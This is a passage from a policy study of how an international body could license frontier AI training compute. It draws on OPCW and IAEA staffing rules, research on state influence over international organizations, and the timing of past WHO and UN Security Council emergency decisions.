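The terms of 35 OPCW inspectors, 21 of them team leaders, ended in 2023, according to the OPCW's *Rehiring of Inspectors* (2024). Junior inspectors were not ready to take over. The OPCW (2022) had warned that the pandemic had canceled many of the inspections on which new inspectors would have learned the job.

The members let the Director-General rehire former inspectors for up to three years, as long as rehired inspectors fill no more than a fifth of inspector posts. The members call this an "exceptional and interim measure", but they first approved it in 2014 and have renewed it four times.

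Other professional staff got exceptions later. In November 2023 the OPCW (2023) conceded that the limit might make the secretariat less effective, and allowed up to ten people to stay for up to three extra years. In March 2025 the OPCW (2025) agreed that up to 20 former employees at a time could return for a second seven years, normally after a three-year break.

Rehiring was the harder change to agree on. Some delegations feared it would further disadvantage under-represented regions, according to *Report by the Co-Facilitators on the Tenure Policy* (Gordon and Ward Neiman, 2023). Susannah Gordon, New Zealand's ambassador, argued in 2024 that a few carefully chosen rehires could improve the geographic balance. Rehiring could have either effect, depending on whom the Director-General picks.

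The OPCW has an unusual reason to keep its experienced staff. Its members finished destroying their declared stockpiles in July 2023, so fewer people anywhere now learn to handle chemical weapons. The OPCW's *Medium-Term Plan of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons 2025–2028* (2025) makes preventing the loss of this knowledge an objective, as the agency prepares for large missions in Syria. Knowledge of frontier AI is different because many people are acquiring it, but it goes out of date so quickly that an engineer who left a leading laboratory seven years ago would have left before ChatGPT existed.

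### The IAEA's looser rule

The IAEA enforces its limit less strictly. Its *Staffing of the Agency's Secretariat* (2025) reports that 249 regular professional staff left in the two years to June 2025, or about 11% a year. A strict seven-year limit would remove at least 14% a year. All 1,136 who remained would have to leave within seven years under such a limit, but the agency expected 277 to reach retirement age in that time and another 83 to finish a final contract.

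The agency still had 199 of its 1,335 posts vacant, up from 144 two years earlier. It blamed tight budgets for the increase, so rotation was not the main cause.

An agency whose staff stay for long careers can still lose many of them at once if they are close in age. In *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2005), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits public programs for Congress, found that 38 of the IAEA's 75 senior inspectors and safeguards managers were due to retire within five years. GAO also reported that the IAEA had refused to hire a rare specialist in environmental samples because he was 62, its retirement age at the time. The United States instead hired him as a part-time consultant to the IAEA, at a higher cost.

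### A team of seventy

If a compute custodian employs 70 specialists for seven years each, with start dates spread evenly, ten leave and ten arrive each year, and the average specialist has three and a half years of experience in the job. If each served 28 years instead, two or three would leave each year and the average would be 14 years.

| | Seven-year limit | 28-year careers |
|---|---|---|
| Leave each year | 10 | 2.5 |
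| Average experience | 3.5 years | 14 years |
| In their first two years | 20 | 5 |
| Former insiders after 28 years | 280 | 70 |

The third row matters because IAEA officials told the GAO that new inspectors, technicians and engineers usually needed one to two years to become fully capable. Vacancies make the shortage worse, as the IAEA takes six to nine months to process a vacancy after applications close. If each post stood empty for nine months between holders, about seven of the 70 would be vacant at any time, and if training took two years, only about 45 would be held by a fully capable person. A custodian could avoid most of these gaps by recruiting early, since it would know seven years ahead when each contract had to end. The GAO found that the IAEA often hired a replacement only after the post was empty.

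A new custodian that hired all 70 in its first year would face a worse problem, because they would all reach the limit together. It could prevent this by giving the first recruits contracts of different lengths.

Ten departures a year among the people guarding keys means canceling someone's access about every five weeks. Former guards know the building, the routines and which colleagues are in debt, and most would go home to live under a government that might ask them about these things. They should therefore leave without anything they could still use. The key can stay inside a device that makes signatures but never reveals the key. The custodian then only has to cancel a departing guard's badge and codes. If guards could copy the key, each departure might require new public keys in millions of chips.

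### Pay and the EU's AI Office

The UN system sets professional pay by comparison with the best-paid national civil service, in practice that of the United States, plus a margin for working abroad. The OPCW uses the same grades. In 2025 it advertised a mid-level post in its inspectorate at about $126,000 a year. The director of verification, one of its most senior technical officials, would earn about $191,000. The OPCW kept the notice for that job, *Director, Verification (D-2) (Re-opened)*, open until May 2026 to attract more candidates.

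These are good salaries for a chemist, especially since international officials usually pay no national income tax. Technical staff at leading AI companies can easily earn more than $1 million a year, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, about eight times the salary of the inspectorate post.

The EU's AI Office, which enforces European rules on general-purpose models, is the closest existing test of whether a public body can hire technical experts. Its advertised salaries ran from $55,000 to $120,000. The Centre for Future Generations' *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* criticized the office for having neither a head of AI safety nor a lead scientific adviser after 100 days. Britain's AI Safety Institute had taken less than three months to hire people with a combined 50 years of experience at frontier laboratories. Euronews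 (2025) reported that the European office still lacked its scientific adviser in May 2025, despite dozens of applications.

It has since grown. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* quotes the Commission as saying that more than 40 people work in the safety unit, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. A public body can therefore recruit technical staff on official salaries, though a cybersecurity background is not the same as experience training a frontier model. The office also limits how long staff can stay. In July 2026 the European Commission (2026) advertised one-year contracts, extendable to a total of six years.

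A custodian could afford to pay more. Thirty reviewers at $1 million each would cost $30 million, or 15% of the $200 million budget imagined earlier. It would be harder to persuade governments to pay an engineer several times as much as the Director-General. Many of the best candidates also own shares in the companies whose requests they would judge. Higher pay would not remove that conflict of interest, so the treaty would have to require them to sell their shares.

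### Nationality and mutual distrust

Recruiters for an international body also have to consider nationality. The IAEA had professional staff from 108 of its 180 members in 2025, and its General Conference wants more from developing countries. The agency also compares the number of staff from each region with the share of the budget that region contributes. By that measure, the Far East was 52 people short and North America 31. A compute custodian that used both standards would face pressure to hire more people both from countries with hardly any frontier AI and from those with the most.

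A secretariat has no police or intelligence service, so it would have to rely heavily on a candidate's own government for a background check. That government could use the check to keep out a critic or vouch for a spy. Some hires may also need that government's approval. IAEA officials told the GAO in 2005 that this could be the case for satellite imagery analysts, because their work was sensitive. The US and Chinese governments would probably consider knowledge of frontier AI training at least as sensitive.

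Excluding the nationals of hostile states would reduce one security risk but make the staff less credible. The IAEA had seven Iranians and one Israeli on its regular professional staff in June 2025, while it was trying to verify Iran's uranium. It can manage the risk partly by controlling which files each person sees. A custodian could do the same and require two reviewers from rival countries to examine each request. An American and a Chinese engineer would be unlikely to conspire, but they might disagree whenever their governments did. Statistical studies can test whether officials favor their home countries.

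### Experts paid by their own governments

Governments often fill staffing gaps by lending people. Under secondment, an employer lends an employee to an international organization for a fixed period and takes the person back afterward. The IAEA also uses "cost-free experts", whose governments pay some or all of the cost for one to seven years. In 2022 states paid for 35 such experts and 24 junior officers in the safeguards department, according to GAO's 2024 audit *Nuclear Nonproliferation*. Their work included nuclear fuel analysis, training and data evaluation.

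Staff loans can bring in experts whom official salaries would not attract. But a lent expert who offends the home government may have no job to return to, even though the treaty forbids the expert to take that government's instructions. Vladimir Yakimetz, a Soviet official on loan to the UN, sought asylum in the United States in February 1983. His UN superiors wanted to keep him, but the organization let his contract expire that December because it considered him on loan and believed it could not extend the loan without Soviet consent. The UN's Administrative Tribunal ruled against him, and the International Court of Justice let the judgment stand in 1987.

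Countries also provide this help unevenly. Of the 410 safeguards support tasks the IAEA was tracking in 2022, the United States had taken on 105 and China three. If a compute custodian relied on loaned staff to the same extent, China could reasonably object that American employees were reading its companies' training plans.

The IAEA pays its inspectors only from the regular budget, which keeps donors away from its most sensitive jobs. Its stated reason is that voluntary money is unreliable, but the rule also protects independence. If a compute custodian barred donors from funding its reviewers and signers, it should probably also bar them from funding the people who write the signing software. A programmer on loan could leave a hidden flaw that affected every training run, not just the one that a reviewer on loan might wrongly approve.

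### Long careers or short ones

Long service gives staff time to learn the work and become loyal to the organization, but it also gives a government more time to find out what those staff want or fear. Suppose that each year 1% of uncompromised staff fall under some government's control and stay that way until they leave. In a team of 70, a seven-year limit would leave about 2.4 people compromised at any time, while 28-year careers would leave about nine.

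That calculation assumes that both groups resist pressure equally well, which is doubtful. Staff limited to seven years all need another job afterward, and their most likely employers are their home governments and the companies they have been regulating. If this made them about four times as likely to give in each year, the two teams would have the same number of compromised people. Nobody has measured either rate, so the calculation is not enough to choose between the two teams.

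A custodian could address reviewers' next jobs directly by paying them for two years after they leave, during which they may not work for an applicant company. IAEA staff earn the right to a deferred pension after five years, and a custodian could add a larger one that former staff would lose if they broke this rule. Neither measure would help much against a government that threatened a staff member's family.

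### Which jobs need frontier expertise

The choice need not be the same for everyone, because guarding a key and judging a request are different jobs.

| Task | Expertise needed | Suitable staff |
|---|---|---|
| Guard the signing device | Security and strict procedure | Long careers, with regular moves between teams |
| Check that a request is complete and approved | Ordinary technical training | Long careers |
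| Compare declared compute with measurements | Data centers and chips | Medium or long careers |
| Judge whether a training plan is honest or dangerous | Current frontier AI | Short terms, high pay, restrictions on the next job |
| Write and test signing software | Cryptography and hardware security | Long careers, with outside reviewers |

ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet domain names, provides a small precedent for the first job. It uses the master key of the internet's address system at ceremonies held about four times a year, and at least three of the seven volunteers assigned to a site must help unlock the equipment. The volunteers come from many countries and follow a published script. They do not have to decide whether a powerful country's project is too dangerous, so the precedent applies only to guarding a key.

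Separating the jobs would let a custodian recruit most of its staff on ordinary UN terms and spend heavily on perhaps 20 or 30 reviewers. But guards who only follow procedure will sign whatever the reviewers approve. A government that wanted a dangerous run approved would then target the reviewers, who would also be the staff due to leave soonest for other jobs. The custodian could assign reviewers to requests at random and have a second team examine the largest runs without seeing the first team's opinion, but that would require more of the experts who are hardest to hire.

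## Statistical studies of how states influence international bodies

Governments that pressure a reviewer seldom leave written evidence of it. Economists and political scientists have therefore looked for influence in large sets of decisions, testing whether countries that are useful to a powerful state get better treatment than similar countries that are not. Most of this work concerns American influence over aid and lending, because lenders publish how much they pay out and on what terms, while bodies that inspect or authorize publish much less.

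### What an elected Security Council seat is worth

The ten elected members of the UN Security Council resemble rotating keyholders. Each has one vote, serves for two years and cannot stand for immediate re-election. *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (Kuziemko and Werker, 2006) tested whether developing countries received more aid while they were members. It compared each country's aid in years on and off the council between 1946 and 2001, so lasting differences between countries could not explain the result. American aid rose by 59% during membership, or about $16 million a year for a typical country.

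The increase in aid was larger in years when more was happening at the Council, which Kuziemko and Werker measured by the number of *New York Times* articles about it. In quiet years members got essentially nothing extra, but in the busiest years their American aid rose by nearly 170%, or about $45 million.

Vote buying best explains the link between seats and aid. The extra aid largely disappeared once a country left its seat, whereas it should have lasted if the seat had drawn attention to a poor country's needs. Aid also did not rise before the election year, as would be expected if a country's growing prominence had brought it both the seat and the aid. Governments campaign for seats years ahead, so they cannot choose a term that will coincide with a war. Kuziemko and Werker did not test whether the money changed any votes, because nobody can observe how a country would have voted without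 it.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. If seats made no difference, chance alone would produce an average at least as far from zero as 59% about one time in twenty. To get the 170% figure, Kuziemko and Werker counted a year without aid as a year with one dollar, which gives great weight to countries that went from no aid to some. When they left those years out, the increase in busy years fell to about 40%.

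UN development aid rose by only 8% on average, too little to distinguish from zero. Of the five largest UN aid agencies, only UNICEF, the children's agency, showed a clear effect, giving Council members 63% more aid in busy years. Every head of UNICEF since 1947 had been American. A state with influence over one secretariat may therefore be able to use that secretariat's money to influence a panel elsewhere, although some of the UNICEF money may have been American gifts earmarked for those countries.

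These sums are surprising because elected members' votes rarely change the outcome. On a standard measure of how often a member's vote turns a losing coalition into a winning one, each elected member has less than 0.2% of the Council's voting power and each permanent member has 19.6%. Under a 4-of-5 rule, every keyholder would have 20%. The United States also wanted the elected members' votes because a unanimous Council makes a war look more legitimate. Chips would only count signatures, so a buyer could ignore the keyholders who had already agreed and spend everything on the one it still needed.

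### Rewards for voting with the United States

In *Bilateral or Multilateral?* (2021), Dreher, Lang and colleagues added voting data that earlier work lacked, collecting every vote on 2,530 UN Security Council decisions from 1946 to 2015. They separated members that sided with the United States all year from those that disagreed at least once, and compared the aid and loans each group received since 1960 with those received by developing countries outside the Council.

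| Source of money | Always voted with the United States | Disagreed at least once | Clear difference between the two groups? |
|---|---|---|---|
| American aid | 42% more | 1% more, not significant | Yes |
| IMF loans | 51% more | 20% less, not significant | Yes |
| World Bank loans | 51% more | 16% more, not significant | No |

Friendly countries tended to receive American aid directly, while less friendly ones got loans from the IMF and the World Bank. Dreher, Lang and colleagues think this is because Congress and voters would object to direct payments to an unfriendly government but are less likely to notice a loan from an international body. American aid to Tanzania, which often voted with Washington, rose from $38 million to $116 million when it joined the Council in 1975. Bangladesh was drifting away from the United States when it served in 1979. Its American aid fell that year, but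 its IMF commitments rose from zero to $85 million. An auditor who looked only for direct payments to a keyholder's government would miss a bargain made through a loan from an international body.

Earlier work on the IMF found a smaller and narrower effect. *Global Horse Trading* (Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland, 2008) used records for 197 countries from 1951 to 2004. Elected Council members were in an IMF program 34% of the time and other countries 28% of the time. Comparing each country with itself reduced the gap to 4.2 percentage points. Members that got a loan got one of ordinary size. *Development aid and international politics* (2009), by the same researchers, found that the World Bank likewise gave Council members more projects but not larger loans. This is compatible with the 51% in the table, because that calculation includes countries with no loan, so the figure can rise when more countries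 borrow.

A gap of a few points is weak evidence about any one country. Tanzania entered its first IMF program the year it joined the Council. The IMF attributed the loan largely to the oil crisis, and nobody can prove otherwise from a single case.

### Why the correlations are hard to read

States may support the organizations and governments that already agree with them. If a country votes with the United States and receives American aid, the aid may have bought the vote, or the two governments may simply be friends. Comparing a country with itself over time removes the effect of friendships that never change. Dreher, Lang and colleagues also accounted for changes in friendship by using General Assembly votes, which show how close a country is to the United States each year. They still could not rule out that members who voted with the United States differed in some other way, because governments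 choose how to vote.

Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland found that regional turn-taking and term limits make the timing of a country's membership in the UN Security Council largely unrelated to its economic needs. But *Foreign aid provision and election to the United Nations Security Council* (2025) reports that states which give more aid are more likely to win election, which suggests that money can help a state obtain a seat as well as reward it for having one. That finding concerns donors more than the poor countries in the other studies.

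A compute treaty could avoid both problems by drawing its rotating keyholders by lot from a list of qualified states. No state could then buy its way onto the panel. Researchers could also compare the states drawn with those that were not. If both groups were large enough, any lasting difference between them in aid, loans or trade terms would be good evidence that other governments were paying for signatures. With only two or three rotating keys, collecting enough cases would take decades.

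### Staff who anticipate what the largest funder wants

A secretariat can favor a powerful state without receiving any instructions. In *Pleasing the Principal*, Clark and Dolan (2020) studied the conditions, or required policy changes, that the World Bank attached to general budget loans between 2005 and 2018. They used votes in the UN General Assembly to measure how closely each borrower aligned with the United States. Moving from the most aligned position to the least aligned was associated with about 30% more conditions, covering about 60% more policy areas. The typical loan after 2012 had seven or eight conditions, so a 30% increase is roughly two more.

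Countries on the Security Council did not receive fewer conditions, which suggests that borrowers were not trading favors for easier terms. Clark and Dolan also interviewed officials, who could not recall anyone asking them to weaken a loan's conditions and were surprised by the main finding. Clark and Dolan conclude that the staff themselves produce the pattern. Some may want to please the United States, which provides the most money, while others may share its view of which countries are responsible. The Bank is based in Washington, its president is by tradition American, and about a quarter of its staff were American.

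The result for the number of conditions lost statistical significance when Clark and Dolan dropped the loans with missing data, which were more than 40% of the total, and also when they allowed for differences between individual years. The result for the range of policy areas remained significant in both tests.

Reviewers at a compute custodian might ask more questions of applicants from countries that the main funder distrusts, and so delay their licenses. Treaty rules against outside instructions would not prevent this, because nobody would have given the reviewers an instruction.

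### Intervention in urgent cases

Randall Stone, a political scientist, argues that powerful states leave an organization alone most of the time but override its procedures when something important is at stake, and that other members tolerate this because they want the powerful state to stay. In *The Scope of IMF Conditionality* (2008), he found that American influence reduced the range of conditions on IMF loans, but only for countries that mattered to the United States and were in enough trouble to ask for its help. In ordinary cases the staff decided. The theory is hard to test because a researcher who knows that a state intervened may call the case important for that reason.

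Research on the World Bank also suggests that influence varies over time. Fleck and Kilby (2001), in *World Bank Independence*, examined lending to 110 countries and found significant American influence that varied from one presidential administration to another. Kersting and Kilby (2016), in *Do Domestic Politics Shape U.S. Influence in the World Bank?*, reanalyzed four earlier studies and found that the evidence of influence came from years when the president's party did not control all of Congress, perhaps because presidents who had less control over American aid turned to the Bank instead. Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland looked for the same pattern at the IMF and found no robust evidence of it.

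States that are unhappy with an organization can also put pressure on it. Carnegie and Clark (2020) studied World Bank reforms from 1944 to 2018. The Bank usually rewarded allies of its major shareholders, but when it was performing badly it made concessions to other countries to discourage unrest or departures. A custodian that had just approved a harmful training run might similarly make its largest concessions to states that were threatening to leave.

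Some researchers have found little or no favoritism. Malik and Stone studied individual World Bank projects and did not find the geopolitical motives that appear in country-level studies. They were concerned about multinational companies, which can try to influence the Bank through member governments or through the evaluations that affect project managers' careers. A compute custodian would face the same risk if it promoted reviewers for clearing requests quickly. In *Institutional Autonomy and Donor Strategic Interest in Multilateral Aid*, Denly also questions whether donors' strategic interests are the main force behind multilateral aid.

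### Which nationalities hold the senior posts

Novosad and Werker (2014), in *Who Runs the International System?*, recorded the nationalities of the most senior officials in the UN Secretariat over about 60 years. Small, rich democracies such as the Nordic countries had the most posts relative to their size. Economic and military power, democracy, and spending on diplomacy all helped a country win posts. American influence declined over the period, but the Secretariat's leaders still came from countries politically closer to the United States than the world as a whole. The study doesn't show whether officials of different nationalities make different decisions once in office.

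A few senior UN posts have in practice gone repeatedly to nationals of particular states. Under a General Assembly rule quoted in the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Exploring Member State Dominance Over UN Senior Appointments*, nationals of one state should not normally succeed each other in a senior post. Yet France has kept the top post in peacekeeping, the United States in political affairs, Russia in counter-terrorism and Britain in humanitarian aid, according to Global Observatory's *Why Race and Gender Matter in National Monopolies at the UN* (2024). If the same pattern developed at a compute custodian, one permanent member of the Security Council might always supply the head of licensing and another the head of chip security.

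Across 25 UN agencies between 1996 and 2022, a country gained professional staff when one of its nationals was in charge. This seems to be partly because the leader's government gave more voluntary funding. Countries with close ties to the leader's country also gained staff. The agencies included the IAEA, and little other statistical evidence covers a security body. Comparing each country's staff in an agency before and after a change of leader makes the result more convincing, but a government that is already increasing its involvement may win both the top job and the extra posts. Meanwhile, UN secretariats have on the whole become more representative of the world's population.

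Recent studies suggest that it matters who an international organization's officials are. *Biased Bureaucrats and the Policies of International Organizations* (Valentin Lang, Lukas Wellner and Alexandros Kentikelenis, 2025) found that the terms of an IMF loan depend partly on which staff member leads the mission. *Climate Cascades* (Richard Clark and Noah Zucker, 2024) found that IMF staff paid more attention to climate change after working on countries vulnerable to it. Staff with this much room to act on their own views do more than carry out governments' orders. But an applicant for a compute license would have reason to complain if the decision depended on which reviewer it got.

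### Experiments on officials and the public

Experiments avoid the problem of friendship by randomly assigning participants to versions of a question that differ in one detail. With enough participants, the groups will be alike on average, so any large difference in their answers must come from that detail.

*Biased Policy Professionals* (2019), by Sheheryar Banuri, Stefan Dercon and Varun Gauri, tested how staff of the World Bank and Britain's aid ministry interpret data. Some participants saw a table of numbers about a skin cream, and others saw the same numbers presented as evidence on minimum wages. About two thirds of the World Bank staff read the skin-cream table correctly, but fewer than half read the minimum-wage table correctly, and their mistakes tended to fit their political views. Letting participants discuss problems with one another reduced some of the biases, which is a further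 argument for pairing reviewers from rival countries.

For *Why Does Aid Not Target the Poorest?* (2021), Ryan Briggs asked World Bank project leaders to compare invented projects whose features varied at random. The leaders thought aid worked better in poor and remote areas but was harder to deliver there. They also thought recipient governments were the most interested in directing aid for political ends. Staff at a custodian might likewise see more pressure from applicants' governments than from the great powers on the board.

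In *The Elite–Citizen Gap in International Organization Legitimacy* (2022), Lisa Dellmuth and colleagues used surveys to show that elites in Brazil, Germany, the Philippines, Russia and the United States had more confidence in international bodies than the general public did. In an experiment, *Elite Communication and the Popular Legitimacy of International Organizations* (2021), Dellmuth and Jonas Tallberg showed people in Britain, Germany and the United States statements for or against several organizations. Criticism changed opinions more than praise did, and statements by governments or campaign groups had more effect than statements by the organizations themselves. If a large government accused a custodian of bias, the custodian would therefore find it hard to regain public confidence through its own statements.

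Answers to hypothetical questions leave out what matters most in the case histories, because no participant stands to lose a job, a bank account or a visa. Officials also know they are expected to say that they ignore governments. Researchers can partly get around their reluctance to admit otherwise by giving half the staff a list of four harmless statements and the other half the same list plus "a government has pressed me about a decision". Everyone reports only how many statements are true, and the difference between the two averages estimates the share of staff who have been pressed. With a staff of 70, however, the margin of error would be nearly 50 percentage points either way.

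A custodian could learn more by testing its reviewers during their normal work. It could add invented training plans to their files, identical except for the applicant's country, and compare the decisions. The reviewers would not know which plans were invented. The test would take years, because the custodian would need about 350 invented plans for a good chance of detecting a gap of 15 percentage points in approval rates.

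### How the statistics compare with the case histories

In both kinds of evidence, pressure grows with the stakes. The United States paid most for Council votes in newsworthy years, and it moved against Bustani while making its case against Iraq. Yemen's experience also fits. After Yemen refused to support the use of force against Iraq in 1990, it lost all $70 million of its American aid and got no IMF program for six years, according to Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland.

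Case histories and statistical studies give different accounts of how influence works. The case histories describe many threats, vetoes and sanctions, while Clark and Dolan found favoritism with no sign of pressure. These accounts can both be true if open fights happen mainly when officials fail to anticipate what a powerful state wants. Averages also obscure the officials who refuse. ElBaradei's 2003 report on Iraq would be one entry among thousands in a database of routine decisions, though a designer can learn more from it than from most of the others about how an official behaves under extreme pressure.

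These estimates come from lending bodies and could be too low or too high for a compute custodian. The United States never applies to the World Bank for a loan, so staff can please it only by favoring its friends. At a custodian, the largest funder's own companies would probably submit the most requests, so staff would be more directly tempted to be lenient. Lenders can also make a loan slightly easier or harder, whereas a custodian can only give or withhold its signature. On the other hand, Clark and Dolan expect staff to behave this way where one state, or a few similar ones, dominates an organization. Staff whose salaries came equally from the United States and China could not please both by leaning toward either.

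## Timing records of emergency decisions

A reviewer who favors no government can still respond too late. A computer makes a digital signature in a fraction of a second, and a careful keyholder who has to open a safe and check the request needs only minutes. Most of the time in an emergency goes into noticing the danger and agreeing on a response, and past emergencies give some idea of how long this takes.

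### Three emergency declarations by the World Health Organization

Under the International Health Regulations, WHO's Director-General can declare a public health emergency of international concern, normally after consulting a committee of outside experts. WHO announced on 23 March 2014 that Ebola had broken out in Guinea. It declared an emergency on 8 August, 138 days later, when nearly 1,000 people had died.

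On 4 June, senior WHO staff in Africa proposed declaring an emergency over Ebola, according to internal documents described in CBS News' *Political considerations delayed WHO Ebola response, emails show*. An official in Geneva advised against it. On 10 June, a memo warned the Director-General, Margaret Chan, that the affected countries could see a declaration, or even a committee meeting, as a "hostile act". The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention activated its emergency center on 9 July, a month before WHO declared an emergency.

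CTV News' *Politics played no role in Ebola emergency declaration* reports that WHO denied any political role in the decision. WHO said it had been waiting to see whether the virus would threaten countries beyond the three whose shared borders people constantly crossed. That happened when a sick traveler from Liberia reached Nigeria on 20 July, so even by this account WHO took another 19 days to declare an emergency.

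The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel (2015), which reviewed the response at the request of WHO's members, called the delays in declaring an emergency "significant and unjustifiable". The causes it listed included concerns about challenging governments and harming their economies, unreliable data, and the criticism WHO had received for declaring an emergency over swine flu in 2009. The economic worry was reasonable, since more than 40 countries later restricted travel or trade beyond what WHO advised. A keyholder deciding whether to halt a training run would also know that the halt was certain to do harm, while the harm it was meant to prevent might never happen.

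WHO was faster with Covid-19. *COVID-19* (2021), by the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, says that reports of unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan reached WHO by three routes on 31 December 2019. WHO asked China for verification on 3 January and alerted all governments on 5 January. The expert committee met on 22 and 23 January and split over whether to declare an emergency. The Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared one on 30 January, after visiting China and hearing the committee again.

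The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response thought the outbreak had probably met the criteria by 22 January, so the disagreement delayed the declaration by about eight days. The panel mainly blamed regulations that required slow, confidential verification. A background paper by its staff, *The World Health Organization* (2021), put more weight on politics, arguing that WHO is cautious about criticizing members because it relies on their goodwill and on a few large donors. That is plausible, but neither review links politics to the January decision as closely as the leaked memo links diplomatic worries to the delay over Ebola.

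Most governments then did little until March. A declaration is only advice to them, whereas a keyholder's decision would take effect on locked chips without any government having to act.

In 2026, WHO took 12 days to declare an emergency after an alert about a deadly unknown illness in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. According to WHO (2026), the alert arrived on 5 May and a laboratory identified a rare Ebola virus on 15 May. Tedros, the Director-General, declared the emergency on 17 May. He said in a briefing (WHO, 2026) that no Director-General had ever done so before convening the expert committee, which met two days later and agreed with him. The decision came two days after the laboratory result, but the first known patient had fallen ill three weeks before that. A custodian of AI compute that could sign a decision in minutes would still act three weeks late if its staff took that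 long to notice a dangerous training run.

### The Security Council at its fastest and slowest

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990, and the Security Council demanded its withdrawal the same day. Four days later the Council imposed a trade embargo. It could act this quickly because it was clear who had attacked whom and no permanent member wanted to protect Iraq. Authorizing force was harder and took until 29 November, 119 days after the invasion, while the United States assembled an army and the votes.

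The Council's response to Covid-19 was much slower, although it involved no troops. Secretary-General António Guterres called for a worldwide ceasefire on 23 March 2020 so that countries could fight the disease. The Council backed him on 1 July, 100 days later. The background paper by the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response attributes the difficulty largely to a dispute over whether the resolution should mention WHO, which the United States was planning to leave. In 2014, when there was no such dispute, the Council passed a resolution on Ebola 41 days after WHO declared an international health emergency, compared with 153 days for Covid-19.

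The Council can also act quickly and make matters worse. In January 1994, the commander of the UN force in Rwanda warned UN headquarters that extremists were preparing to exterminate Tutsi. The mass killing of Tutsi began on 7 April. Two weeks later, the Council voted to cut the force to 270 people. It reversed itself on 17 May and authorized 5,500, but most arrived after the killing had ended.

### Two inspection rules written for speed

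The chemical weapons and test-ban treaties set deadlines in hours because their drafters expected governments to stall. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can request a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory. The Executive Council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection, which takes the votes of three quarters of all its members, or 31 of 41. They must find the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision. If both sit on the council, the inspection goes ahead if at least nine of the other 39 members don't vote to stop it.

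The inspected state can still argue about which area the inspectors may enter. It gets at least 12 hours' notice of their arrival, and then has up to 108 hours after they arrive in the country to give them access. Inspectors may therefore wait about five days for access even when the decision was made in 12 hours.

The test-ban treaty gives its council 96 hours to decide on a request for an inspection, which needs 30 of 51 votes to go ahead. The 30-vote threshold was a late compromise with China, which had wanted two thirds. The team must arrive within six days of the request because the evidence fades. The aftershocks of an underground explosion die down, and one of the radioactive gases that inspectors look for has a half-life of about five days. Computer logs last until someone deletes them, which an operator can do in seconds.

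Governments have never used either procedure outside exercises. The chemical weapons treaty has been in force since 1997, and the OPCW has rehearsed challenge inspections, but no member has requested one. The test-ban treaty is not in force, so its organization has only held exercises, including a large one in Jordan in 2014. A 12-hour deadline helps only if a government is willing to request an inspection, and a government that did so might have to reveal its intelligence, might be embarrassed if inspectors found nothing, and could expect a similar request in return.

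Members who stay away to avoid taking sides help the accused state under the test-ban rule, because their absence counts against an inspection. They hurt that state under the chemical weapons rule, where absence counts in favor of an inspection and delay also works against the accused.

| Decision | Clock starts | Clock stops | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| WHO, Ebola, 2014 | Outbreak announced, 23 March | Emergency declared, 8 August | 138 days |
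| WHO, Covid-19 | First reports, 31 December 2019 | Emergency declared, 30 January 2020 | 30 days |
| WHO, Ebola, 2026 | First alert, 5 May | Emergency declared, 17 May | 12 days |
| Security Council, Kuwait, 1990 | Invasion, 2 August | Withdrawal demanded, 2 August | Same day |
| | | Embargo, 6 August | 4 days |
| | | Force authorized, 29 November | 119 days |
| Security Council, Rwanda, 1994 | Killing begins, 7 April | Larger force authorized, 17 May | 40 days |
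| Security Council, Covid-19, 2020 | Call for ceasefire, 23 March | Resolution, 1 July | 100 days |
| Challenge inspection (rule only) | Request | Council's time to object ends | 12 hours |
| Test-ban inspection (rule only) | Request | Council must have voted | 96 hours |

The measured delay depends on the starting point. WHO took 138 days to declare an emergency over Ebola in 2014, but only 65 if counted from the day staff proposed a declaration. These cases may also overstate the typical delay, because several of them are famous for a slow response. Still, the IAEA has been no faster. In 1993 its Board took 51 days to report North Korea after the agency demanded a special inspection, and it reported Iran in September 2026, 15 months after the non-compliance finding of June 2025.

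### Renewing, halting and releasing

Even a slow organization should be able to manage routine license renewals, because everyone knows the expiry date in advance. Staff could start a 30-day review two months into a three-month license, but a 138-day review would take longer than the license lasts. A government that wanted concessions could still wait until the last day to object, much as Russia used expiry dates for leverage over aid to Syria. The treaty could exclude objections raised in the final two weeks unless they relied on new evidence.

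An urgent halt leaves much less time to decide. Scher and colleagues calculated that sixteen H100 chips would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week. At that rate, 16,000 chips would perform about 7 × 10²³ FLOP in 12 hours and nearly 6 × 10²⁴ in 96 hours. Their draft treaty sets a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP. If inspectors raised the alarm when such a run began, a council that had to decide within 12 hours could stop it below the ceiling, but one that had 96 hours might not.

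Letting a license lapse can be quicker than voting. If the alarm comes at a random moment during a weekly license, the license has 84 hours left on average, slightly less than the 96 hours, and a blocking minority can refuse to renew it without calling a meeting. Under a weekly license, stopping a run any sooner would require chips that shut down on command, and an operator determined to finish could unplug the connection that carried the command. Licenses that lasted an hour and renewed automatically unless someone objected would stop a run within an hour of an objection, even if the operator disconnected, but they would also shut down compliant data centers whenever the network failed for more than an hour.

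When a release is urgent, every hour of delay hurts the applicant instead. If chips stop running without a signature, for example, a government may need one quickly to get more computing power to fight off a cyberattack or plan relief after an earthquake. It may not want to tell a rival keyholder what a military job is for, and that rival could be the attacker.

A treaty could copy the rule for challenge inspections and grant the release after 12 hours unless three quarters of the council objected. But a state with eleven reliable votes on a council of 41, its own included, could then describe a forbidden training run as self-defense, and the other 30 members could not block it. A safer version would allow quick release only for running models that the custodian had already approved. A government in an emergency could then use the AI it had but would have to wait for permission to train anything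 new.

### Letting the head of the secretariat act alone

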